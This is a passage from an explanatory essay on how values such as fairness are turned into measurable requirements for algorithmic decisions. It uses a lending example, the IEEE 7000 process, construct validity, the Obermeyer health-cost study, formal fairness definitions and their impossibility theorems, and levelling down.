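It would have passed with a limit of five points. A three-point gap means refusing up to 18 people in group B who can repay and would have got a loan at group A's approval rate, and a five-point gap means refusing up to 30. The lender has to explain why 18 is tolerable and 30 is not. Statistics narrows the choice a little, because with this many applicants the margin of error on the gap is about 3.5 points either way, so a one-point limit would mostly pick up chance differences. The lender would need roughly 12 times as many applicants to bring the margin down to one point. But a gap too small to detect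 may still be unfair, and the lender could reasonably aim for zero and require an investigation at three points.

The team could also meet the limit by approving fewer people in group A. Rejecting 16 more of them would lower that group's rate to 88 percent, and the model would pass without helping anyone in group B. If the lender objects to this result, it cares about something besides equal chances, perhaps that people who can repay should get loans, and it should add that norm to the hierarchy.

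### Starting from repair

Suppose the lender's archive shows that between 1990 and 2005 its staff refused almost everyone from four districts, whatever their income, and that most people living there belonged to group B. Corrective justice starts from that wrong, so the norm might be that the lender should put the people it wrongly refused as close as it can to the position they would otherwise have been in. A matching requirement is that within a year the lender traces everyone it refused in those districts whose recorded income met the standard it used elsewhere, and offers each of them the extra interest they paid to other lenders.

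An auditor could check this against the archive, but would need different records about different people. A lender with no gap in its current approval rates could still owe all of these payments. The two requirements could even conflict. If the lender made amends through easier approval, and so approved 97 percent of the group B applicants who were able to repay, that rate would be seven points above group A's and would break the lender's own three-point limit.

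The lender also faces different choices here. It has to decide whether it owes something only to the people it refused or also to their children, how far back to look, and when it has done enough. It must also choose between offering money and offering credit, which may not help someone whom the earlier refusals left unable to afford a loan. Curto and Comim report that different theories of justice also lead to different choices in hiring software. Under one theory, the software would give priority to applicants from poorer areas. Under another, it would favour groups that have suffered discrimination, an approach its supporters call "algorithmic reparation".

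The hierarchy can't settle which starting point the lender should adopt, but it can show people with different starting points that they agree at lower levels. Someone who wants equal treatment and someone who wants repair may both ask the lender to stop using postcodes in the model. The first objects because a postcode doesn't make a person less able to repay, and the second because it lets past refusals affect new decisions. Van de Poel borrows John Rawls's term "overlapping consensus" for this kind of agreement. Support can therefore grow as well as shrink as a value is translated into requirements.

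### From a diagram to a procedure

A company also needs to know whom to consult, in what order, and what to write down. The oldest procedure of this kind is value-sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1980s. Designers study which values are at stake and for whom, how people experience the technology, and which technical features help or hinder those values, moving back and forth between the three. They consider indirect stakeholders as well as users, such as a borrower's family in the lender's case. One of value-sensitive design's 17 listed methods sorts features into "flows", which most people want and designers should usually include, and "dams", which some people strongly oppose and designers should avoid.

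Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, credit value-sensitive design with more than 200 case studies but say it never gave companies a strict process to follow. IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, is meant to provide one. Both served on the group that wrote the standard, Spiekermann as vice-chair.

A team following the standard first asks stakeholders three questions, each from a school of moral philosophy. Which values would the system help or harm if people used it at scale? How would it affect their character in the long run? Which of the team's own principles does the system affect that they would want society to keep? The team groups the answers under "core values", each with more concrete "value qualities", and draws on law and philosophy to add what stakeholders missed. Executives and stakeholder representatives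 then rank the groups.

Next, the team turns each quality into an "ethical value requirement", with a testable threshold where possible, and asks what could stop the system from meeting it. For the lender, the core value would be fairness, the quality would be equal access for people equally able to repay, and the requirement would be the three-point limit. One threat is that postcodes act as a stand-in for ethnicity in the model, and the control might be to remove them and repeat the test every quarter. A numbered Value Register links all of these, so someone can later find out why a control exists.

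Under the standard, teams consult stakeholders before they look at any published list of principles, because a list may fix their attention on the values it names. Spiekermann and Winkler support this with an exercise about a system that tracks older customers' location in a fashion shop. Students who had read a list containing privacy named privacy as the main issue, while students who had instead visited the shop and talked to customers named helpfulness. However, the shop visit may explain this difference as well as the list does. The customers' views also aren't final, because the team must consider law and human rights when it ranks the values, which would probably move privacy back up.

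### Tests of the procedure

The main test covers only the early phase. Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, had 71 information systems students plan one of three products: an app for bicycle couriers, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine platform. The students first drew up a conventional product roadmap, and some weeks later answered the three philosophical questions about the same product. On average, the roadmaps contained 5.39 ideas related to values, and the questions produced another 17.78. The roadmaps mentioned no harmful effects, while the answers to the questions mentioned about ten per participant or team.

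The size of the difference is hard to interpret. The roadmap instructions directed students to technology, competitors and users' needs, whereas the first philosophical question was explicitly about harms, so the tasks themselves account for some of the gap. All the students did the tasks in the same order, with six hours of ethics teaching in between. Bednar and Spiekermann didn't count ideas that a student repeated, which if anything lowered the count for the second task. The experiment still shows that people who are taught to look for harms list more of them, but not that they build a better product. The students also almost entirely ignored the environment. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), also based on 71 trainees and three products, reports too many fashionable values and too many that concern only individuals.

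There is less evidence from working organisations. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said that the method changed 80 to 85 percent of how one designs a system, and that he would use it again. At a Viennese telemedicine start-up, students identified 54 ways in which the platform could violate values. Spiekermann (2021), in *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, reports that the start-up's chief executive was not keen to face these problems, let alone pay to avoid them. She concludes that companies must start using the method before they have fixed their business model. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applies the method to a finished product, a career-counselling chatbot, to identify the values that the chatbot undermined.

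*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) describes the IEEE 7000 series as voluntary and developer-centred, and as only partly covering deployment and monitoring. Van de Poel sees the same weakness across the field, where he finds few good examples of designers pursuing several values from start to finish and of someone then systematically evaluating the result.

### Whether the measure fits the concept

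A careful hierarchy can still end in a bad measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) approaches this problem with tools from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't see. A construct is the abstract property to be measured, and operationalisation is choosing something observable to stand for it. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which applies this framework to search rankings, gives teacher quality as an example of a construct. A school might operationalise it as the rise in pupils' test scores.

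Construct validity is the extent to which evidence and theory support using the measure for that construct. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven parts, which the lender could apply to its affordability check as follows:

| Part | Question for the lender |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the check look like a plausible measure of ability to repay? |
| Content validity | Do people share an understanding of "able to repay", and does the check cover all of it? |
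| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures, such as actual repayment? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else, such as having a regular salary? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related events, such as falling behind on rent? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people already know, for instance that losing a job makes repayment harder? |
| Consequential validity | What happens once the lender uses it? Do applicants start to hide their spending? |

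Reliability is separate from validity. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. Suppose the lender had counted anyone with no missed payments on file as able to repay. That measure would be reliable, because two clerks would get the same answer every time. But it would miss what the lender meant, since people who have never borrowed have no file, and a perfect file may belong to someone who skipped meals to keep up the instalments. Validity also depends on the context and comes in degrees, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out, so a measure that works for setting interest rates may not be valid enough for judging fairness.

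Content validity is especially difficult for fairness, because people dispute what the concept includes, and the answer may depend on who takes part in defining it. *Perceived Fairness and the Machine Learning Development Process* (Mishra and Khazanchi, 2025) operationalises perceived fairness as transparency, accountability and representativeness, drawing on earlier research and focus groups with nine developers. None of the scheme's eleven sub-attributes directly compares outcomes between groups, though many rejected applicants would probably ask about that first. A survey to validate the scheme is planned.

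In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people about a system that suggests candidates to recruiters at Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal, and worked with them on definitions and measures of fairness. In the survey they used to find job seekers to interview, 74 of 246 respondents said they had experienced unfair treatment, and they most often suspected age as the cause. Research on bias in AI has concentrated on gender and race, so asking the people affected can change which groups an engineer compares. Still, 26 of the 40 interviewees worked for the company and only nine were job seekers.

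### When cost stood in for need

The best-known failure of this kind comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used example. The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most. They assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need for care, and the software measured need by predicting cost. Both substitutions were convenient, but neither was logically necessary.

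The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital for the years 2013 to 2015. The software computed each score from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked the family doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' health, using diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs.

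At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, 26.3 percent more than white patients, who had 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

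Comparing average costs alone would have missed this, because Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540. But they also had more active chronic illnesses, 1.9 each against 1.2. Dividing cost by illnesses gives roughly $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. This comparison is crude, but it shows how unequal access to care leads to less spending on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Cost therefore measures access as well as need, which is a failure of discriminant validity, and the software could rank patients wrongly even if it predicted cost accurately.

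The researchers also trained new models that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-scoring group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined cost and health reduced that excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

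The replacement label is also a proxy. Chronic conditions enter the record when a doctor diagnoses them, so a count of them will understate the illness of people who rarely see a doctor. The laboratory results help because they show how severe the illness is in patients who do get tested.

The paper didn't name the product, but journalists soon identified it as Impact Pro, from the UnitedHealth subsidiary Optum. In October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to either show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it. Obermeyer and others published a playbook in 2021 that tells health organisations to write down what each algorithm should ideally predict and what it actually predicts. A 2024 federal rule requires many health providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools. The 84 percent reduction was measured on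 past records, so it doesn't show that more Black patients were given a nurse.

### Whether the product embodies the value

Mittelstadt objected that methods like these bring values into the discussion without showing that the product reflects them. Spiekermann quotes his criticism of AI ethics and offers IEEE 7000 as the answer. The Value Register partly answers his objection, because an auditor can use it to trace a control back to a value and test whether the system meets its threshold.

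But the health software could have had a flawless register. A team might have entered need as the value quality, predicted cost as the measure and an accuracy target as the threshold, and the product would have passed while sicker Black patients went without help. The team would still have needed evidence on whether predicted cost was a valid measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues provided that evidence by examining the product's results rather than the process that led to it. Together, specification, a test and a validity study can provide evidence about the product itself, which is more than Mittelstadt allowed.

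This worked partly because doctors largely agree on what counts as illness, and blood tests can check for it without relying on spending. Fairness has no comparable test. The lender can show that its model keeps within three points and that its affordability check predicts well who can repay, but someone who thinks the lender owes repair can correctly object that neither result bears on whether it does. Van de Poel says there are currently no good methods for validating that a design embeds the intended values. Spiekermann concedes that "Ethical success cannot be measured precisely", but thinks managers should pursue it anyway.

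## Fairness as a mathematical constraint

Many computer scientists define fairness as an equation that a model's decisions must satisfy, and have the computer enforce it. They do this because a team can count approvals even if it can never measure ethical success precisely. The lender's three-point limit is already close to such an equation, since anyone with the right records can calculate whether the model meets it.

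The main argument for formal definitions of fairness is their precision. A promise to lend fairly rules out very little, but a company that adopts an equation has said in advance what would break its promise, and people who think it chose the wrong equation can say why. Outsiders can also check whether the company kept its promise. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two definitions that an auditor can test knowing only each person's group, the decision and the true outcome, even if the model's workings are secret. Engineers can also write an equation into code, so that it applies to every applicant without anyone having to remember it.

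### Six definitions

In the formulas below, A is a person's group, Y is the truth about them (1 if an applicant can repay, 0 if not) and Ŷ is the model's decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal). P means probability and the vertical bar means "among", so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the approval rate among members of group a.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the same approval rate in every group:

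P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, on the moral view that all groups have an equal claim to the good on offer. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, think it suits cases such as hiring, where past records are probably prejudiced and nobody agrees on what the right decisions would have been. Hardt and colleagues reject it as a general definition. A lender could choose borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, and still pass the test if the approval rates matched. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would fail if a smaller share of one group could repay.

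Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, compares only the people who can repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

This quantity is the true positive rate, or recall. The idea is that people who would pay back a loan should have the same chance of getting one, which is the norm the invented lender adopted. Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who cannot repay:

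P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

This constraint requires that people with the same true outcome face the same chance of a mistake, whatever their group. A model that works well only for the majority violates it.

Predictive parity reverses the comparison. It starts from the people the model approved and requires the same share of them to be able to repay in each group:

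P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

This share is the positive predictive value, and the idea is that a decision should be equally good evidence about everyone who receives it. Comparing predictive values is easy to confuse with comparing error rates. Mittelstadt and colleagues use prison to explain the difference. Comparing predictive values is like comparing the share of prisoners who are innocent, while comparing error rates is like comparing the share of innocent people who are in prison.

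Calibration applies the same idea to a score S rather than a yes-or-no decision. Among people with a score of 0.7, 70 percent should be able to repay, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If the cutoff is 0.5 and every approved applicant scores 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, then 90 percent of approvals are correct in the first group and 60 percent in the second.

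All these definitions compare groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, objected that group rates can match while individuals are treated in blatantly unfair ways, and proposed individual fairness instead:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

The distance d(x, y) runs from 0, for applicants alike in every way that matters to the decision, to 1, for applicants who are completely different. M(x) gives x's chances of approval and refusal, and D measures how far those chances are from y's. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. A sharp cutoff usually breaks this rule because it treats applicants just above and just below it differently, even though they are nearly alike. The model therefore has to give each applicant a probability of approval and decide by random draw.

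*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links individual fairness to Aristotle's conception of justice as consistency. But someone has to decide how to measure the distance between people, for example whether a nurse on short contracts is closer to a nurse with a permanent job or to a seasonal waiter. Dwork and colleagues admit that this is one of the hardest parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator could impose the measure or a civil rights organisation could propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision.

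Deleting the group from the model's inputs doesn't guarantee any of the six, because other inputs may reveal it. Four of them also depend on the label Y, so any fault in the label affects them too, as when cost is used as a measure of need.

### Three points of intervention

Engineers can change the data before training, the objective during training, or the threshold afterwards. Suppose a benefits office has records on 1,000 past applicants from each of two groups, and that 500 in group A and 200 in group B warranted investigation. A positive decision here flags the applicant for investigation, which is a burden.

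Reweighting makes some records count for more than others in training. A common formula for the weight of a record is:

P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a and Y = y)

A record's weight is the number of records one would expect with its group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Across both groups, 35 percent of applicants warranted investigation, so one would expect 350 in each. The 500 records in group A that warranted investigation therefore get a weight of 0.7, and the 200 in group B get 1.75. The remaining records get a weight of 1.3 in group A and about 0.81 in group B. In the weighted data, both groups have a rate of 35 percent, and a model trained on them is less likely to flag group A more often than group B. Amsterdam's adjustment worked on this principle.

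Reweighting guarantees nothing about the finished model, however. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, report that models trained on such corrected data still showed substantial unfairness. Their own method puts the constraint into the training objective. An ordinary program looks for the model h with the lowest error rate, err(h), while theirs looks for:

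the lowest err(h) such that |rate in group a − overall rate| ≤ ε, for every group a

Demographic parity uses the share of people flagged as the rate, and equal opportunity uses the true positive rate. In both, ε is the tolerance. The program trains a model, finds the constraint it violates most, raises the penalty for violating that constraint, and trains again. It ends with a mixture of models and draws one at random for each decision, so two identical applicants may get different decisions. The method can't enforce predictive parity or calibration, because those are rates among people who receive a given flag or score, and that group changes when the model does.

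*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to decisions with more than two possible results, such as approve, refuse or refer to a colleague.

The tolerance is easy to get wrong. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on ways of reducing bias, one toolkit's version of this method lets two groups differ by up to twice the tolerance an engineer enters. This happens because one group may be above the overall rate by the full tolerance and the other below it by the same amount. The lender would have to enter 0.015 to enforce its three-point limit, because entering 0.03 would allow a gap of six points.

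Changing the threshold is the simplest intervention because it doesn't require retraining the model. The lender approved 510 of the 600 people in group B who could repay, and it could lower that group's threshold until it approved 540, or 90 percent, the same rate as in group A. It would probably also approve more people who couldn't repay. Equalized odds is harder to reach this way because one threshold per group may not match both error rates, so Hardt and colleagues sometimes have to randomise between thresholds. This approach also requires the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides. Agarwal and colleagues note that lenders may lack that information, and that adjusting thresholds may not produce the most accurate model that meets the constraint.

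### Why the definitions conflict

Writing fairness as equations also let researchers prove that some of the equations cannot hold at the same time. The proof needs only four quantities. The base rate (p) is the share of a group that warrants investigation. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those people whom the model flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of everyone else in the group whom it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who warrant investigation.

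In a group of N people, pN warrant investigation and the model correctly flags TPR × pN of them. If PPV is 60 percent, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 right ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each right one. The number of wrong flags is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't warrant investigation gives the false positive rate:

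FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives this equation in a slightly different form. The equation doesn't depend on how predictions are made, so it holds for caseworkers as well as software. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, only the first term differs, so their false positive rates must differ too.

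Take the benefits office again, with a model whose PPV and TPR are both 60 percent in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Investigation warranted | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| PPV | 300 of 500 = 60% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| TPR | 300 of 500 = 60% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| FPR | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% |

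The equation gives the same false positive rates: (0.5/0.5) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A, and (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 0.10 for group B. The model satisfies predictive parity and equal opportunity, but an honest applicant in group A is four times as likely to face a needless investigation as an honest applicant in group B. If a flag delays payment by six weeks, honest applicants wait an extra 2.4 weeks on average in group A and 0.6 in group B. Chouldechova does a similar calculation for a sentencing policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer term.

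If the office equalised the false positive rates, a flag would no longer be equally good evidence in both groups. Suppose it keeps the TPR at 60 percent and somehow brings group A's false positive rate down to 10 percent. The model would then wrongly flag only 50 people in group A, and 86 percent of its flags there would be right, against 60 percent in group B. If the office instead raised group B's false positive rate to 40 percent, the model would wrongly flag 320 people in that group, and only 27 percent of its flags there would be right.

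The same equation explains much of the dispute over COMPAS. The newsroom ProPublica correctly reported that the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, and the manufacturer correctly replied that a high rating was equally reliable for Black and white defendants. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. With equal PPV and equal TPR, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was nearly two to one because the tool also gave high ratings to a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

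Chouldechova's result applies to yes-or-no decisions at a given threshold. If base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, PPV, the false positive rate and the false negative rate cannot all be equal across groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores. They required calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the predicted property, and equal average scores across groups for people who lack it. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. They also proved that a score can approximately meet all three only if base rates are nearly equal or near-perfect prediction is possible.

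These theorems allow one measure to improve without another getting worse, although people often assume otherwise. Suppose the benefits office gets better data, and PPV and TPR both rise from 60 to 80 percent in each group. The false positive rates fall to 20 and 5 percent, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 15, while predictive parity and equal opportunity still hold. The ratio between the rates stays at four to one until the errors disappear, so the theorem still applies, but honest applicants in both groups face half as many needless investigations. Hardt and colleagues similarly point out that equalized odds becomes easier to achieve as a model becomes more accurate. The theorems also don't imply that a particular model has reached the point where a trade-off begins, so it can make sense to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity.

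Kleinberg and colleagues say they aren't recommending how to resolve conflicts between definitions of fairness. In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) argues that the conflict depends on how one formulates the criteria, and that suitably modified versions of equalized odds and predictive parity are compatible.

### Hedden's coins

A conflict between two criteria is a moral dilemma only if fairness really requires both. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that it requires almost none of them, using an imaginary case in which everyone receives a coin at random. Each coin carries a label stating its chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B, and a program predicts whose coin will land heads. It reads each label, uses that number as the risk score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. No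 other program could be expected to predict better, and this one pays no attention to rooms. Suppose the coins land heads in exact proportion to their labels:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Actual heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| TPR | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| FPR | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
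| PPV | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The program fails demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration. The results differ between the rooms because most coins in room A are easy to call and all those in room B are close to even. Unequal base rates can't be the cause, since half the people in each room get heads. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 would satisfy all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, but it would mean ignoring the labels. Hedden concludes that if a perfectly fair program can violate a criterion, fairness doesn't require that criterion.

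Hedden still accepts that an unequal error rate can be evidence of unfairness, for example by suggesting that a model is using a stand-in for race. He also accepts that calibration is probably not enough for fairness. His claim is only about predictions, so an office could still act unfairly on a fair prediction. In that case, he thinks the remedy may be to change the decision, perhaps by using different thresholds for different groups, or to change society, perhaps through reparations.

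Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that Hedden's case differs morally from most uses of machine learning. A coin's label states a fact about that coin, whereas a lender infers an applicant's score from how other people behaved. They argue that predictions of this kind may have to meet criteria that the coin program doesn't. Nobody could have predicted the coins in room B more accurately, but a lender may make more mistakes about one ethnic group because it never collected the records that would distinguish that group's good borrowers from its bad ones. Comparing error rates would expose that failure, and a requirement to equalise them would give the lender a reason to fix it.

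Hedden anticipates part of this reply. He points out that rooms have no history of oppression and don't influence how coins land, and says that a single fair case that violates a criterion shows the criterion isn't necessary for fairness. He is right as a point of logic, but this leaves open whether a criterion might be necessary for a particular kind of group or decision, which is what an engineer needs to know.

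Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that a decision rule is fair only if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have the same statistical prospects, whatever their socially salient traits. If ability to repay is what justifies giving a loan to one person and not another, this principle comes close to equal opportunity. Suppose everyone predicted to get heads wins a prize, and a person whose coin lands heads has a 90 percent chance of winning in room A and a 60 percent chance in room B. Hedden attributes the difference to luck and does not consider it unfair. If the rooms were ethnic groups and the prize were a loan, many people would say the applicants in room B had a legitimate complaint.

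Calibration is the criterion that passes Hedden's test, but the statistician Sharad Goel argues that it provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable. In the same abstract, for a Columbia talk included in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, he argues that forcing error rates to be equal can harm the groups it is meant to protect. Suppose 70 percent of people in every ethnic group in a district can repay a loan. A lender could give everyone there a score of 0.7 and be perfectly calibrated while ignoring the income records that show which of them can repay. With a cutoff of 0.75, it would refuse the whole district. The invented lender's staff did much the same to four districts before 2005.

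A gap in error rates gives an engineer reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish whether the model is unfair. The cause might be better data on one group, a faulty label, or cases that are harder to predict, and each calls for a different response. In the benefits office, the gap between 40 and 10 percent is mathematically unavoidable at that level of accuracy. The office still has to decide whether it may impose that burden on honest people in group A or should investigate fewer people overall.

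### Levelling down

The lender could have met its three-point limit by refusing 16 more people in group A who were able to repay. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call this levelling down and consider it a common defect of methods that enforce equality between groups. Their main example is a model that predicts lung cancer. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black patients will develop the disease, and the model identifies 90 of the white patients and 70 of the Black patients as high risk.

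The engineers first change the model's least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". The model now catches 80 of the Black patients who are ill, and going further would send too many healthy people for scans. Its detection rate for white patients is still ten points higher. The engineers can close this gap by changing some predictions for white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", until the model catches only 80 of those who are ill. The model then satisfies equal opportunity, but this second change leaves ten more white patients undiagnosed without diagnosing any more Black patients.

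A fairness constraint can leave the better-off group worse off even if no engineer intends it. Software usually looks for the most accurate model that meets the constraint, and changing predictions the model was unsure of loses the least accuracy. Both groups contain such cases, so raising one group partway and lowering the other loses less accuracy than bringing the worse-off group all the way up, which would mean changing predictions the model was more confident about.

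Mittelstadt and colleagues demonstrated the effect with the example code that comes with two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They allowed the model in Fairlearn's introductory example to be more complex, then ran the example with three different metrics. Each time, the disadvantaged group's results improved and the advantaged group's got worse. The same happened when they used IBM's toolkit to reweight data on credit applicants in Germany. These results are milder than the second step in the cancer example, because one group did gain. The objection is that the other group's loss wasn't needed to produce that gain. They also cite computer vision research by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most methods narrowed the gap by lowering average recall in every group.

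A report that gives only the size of the gap between groups doesn't show how many patients the model catches. The gap is zero whether the model catches 90 patients in each group or 50.

The proposed remedy is a minimum rate constraint, which sets a floor for every group instead of requiring equality. For the cancer model it would be:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) ≥ m, for every group a

If m is 80 percent, the model passes after the first step, and making it worse for white patients would achieve nothing. In a test on a standard dataset of adults' incomes, raising the minimum rate of positive predictions increased the rate for women until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose together.

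For the same degree of equality, levelling up usually gives a less accurate model than an equality constraint does. It also produces more false alarms in the disadvantaged group, and the clinic has to pay for the extra scans. These drawbacks may be acceptable in cancer screening, where a missed case is far worse than an unnecessary scan. Levelling up is less attractive for a lender, since some of the additional borrowers would end up with debts they couldn't pay. For burdens such as welfare investigations, the floor would have to apply to the share of honest applicants who are not flagged. Somebody still has to choose m, and Mittelstadt and colleagues offer no formula for it because they think people should decide it locally by discussing how much harm is acceptable.

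Mittelstadt and colleagues don't condemn every case of levelling down. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all to avoid integration. Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences until the state settled whether same-sex couples could have them. The county also treated everyone equally by taking something away, but its aim was to hasten equal marriage. An engineer could likewise withhold a model that works well only for the majority, to force the company to improve it for everyone. When a good is scarce, such as 50 places on a training course, one group's gain may also require another's loss. Strict egalitarians value equality for its own sake, so they need no further reason to level down. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that developers rarely justify levelling down and usually don't know they are doing it.

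### Choosing a metric at work

Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest choosing a measure based on the harm. If people agree on what the right answers are and missed cases cause most of the harm, as in cancer screening, they recommend comparing true positive rates. If false alarms cause most of the harm, as when police mistake someone for a wanted person, they recommend comparing false positive rates or positive predictive values. This narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because those last two measures can lead to opposite conclusions, as they did for the benefits office.

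Under commercial pressure, teams may do little of this reasoning. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 people who work on AI software, with experience across 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy. Interviewees complained of tight schedules, unclear definitions and limited support for metrics, and teams often put fairness behind model performance, deadlines and unfinished features. Twenty-six interviews are too few to estimate how common each problem is, but the complaints came from people in different roles and at different levels of seniority.

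Some requirements are impossible to test as written. Boufaied and colleagues quote one that requires a loan system to treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A developer can't tell from this which rates to compare, and a lender that ignored applicants' finances couldn't judge who was able to repay. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Boufaied and colleagues write that a system is very unlikely to achieve both demographic parity and statistical parity, though most researchers use these as two names for the same equation. Boufaied and colleagues recommend that developers, lawyers, policymakers and others agree on a definition early in a project, before anyone selects a metric.

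*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that companies increasingly use toolkits and guidelines, but that these often fit poorly with particular products, industries and stages of development. *BiMi Sheets* addresses part of this problem by listing which metrics each method supports, what kind of model it works with and what it guarantees.

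Such a list matters because a team's choice of fairness definition can end up depending on what its software supports. The constrained-training methods in the toolkits can enforce demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, but not predictive parity. A team with a deadline will probably use what the toolkit offers, so a team that wanted a flag to be equally reliable for everyone may enforce a definition other than predictive parity. Where base rates differ between groups, this can move the model further from predictive parity.

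## Writing values down for language models

A lender can count its loan approvals and refusals and compare them across groups. This is harder with a language model, because it often produces text rather than decisions that can be counted. For example, someone refused a loan may ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to explain the refusal, draft a complaint or plan a budget. ChatGPT would be unfair if it wrote meeker complaints for women than for men, but engineers have no approval rate to compare and no later event, such as repayment, to show which draft was right. The same model also marks essays and answers medical questions, so a user's sex may be essential to some requests and irrelevant to others.

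### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a large language model (LLM) cannot be fair in general under the strict mathematical definitions of fairness. Some organisations try to make a model fair by keeping sensitive information, such as sex or national origin, out of it. An engineer can delete a column from a lender's table, but ordinary writing has no such column. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice found a trip to South America easy because of her childhood in Portugal. Removing Portugal to hide her national origin would also remove the hint that she went to Brazil. Language models can also guess a writer's age, sex and location from the writer's online posts.

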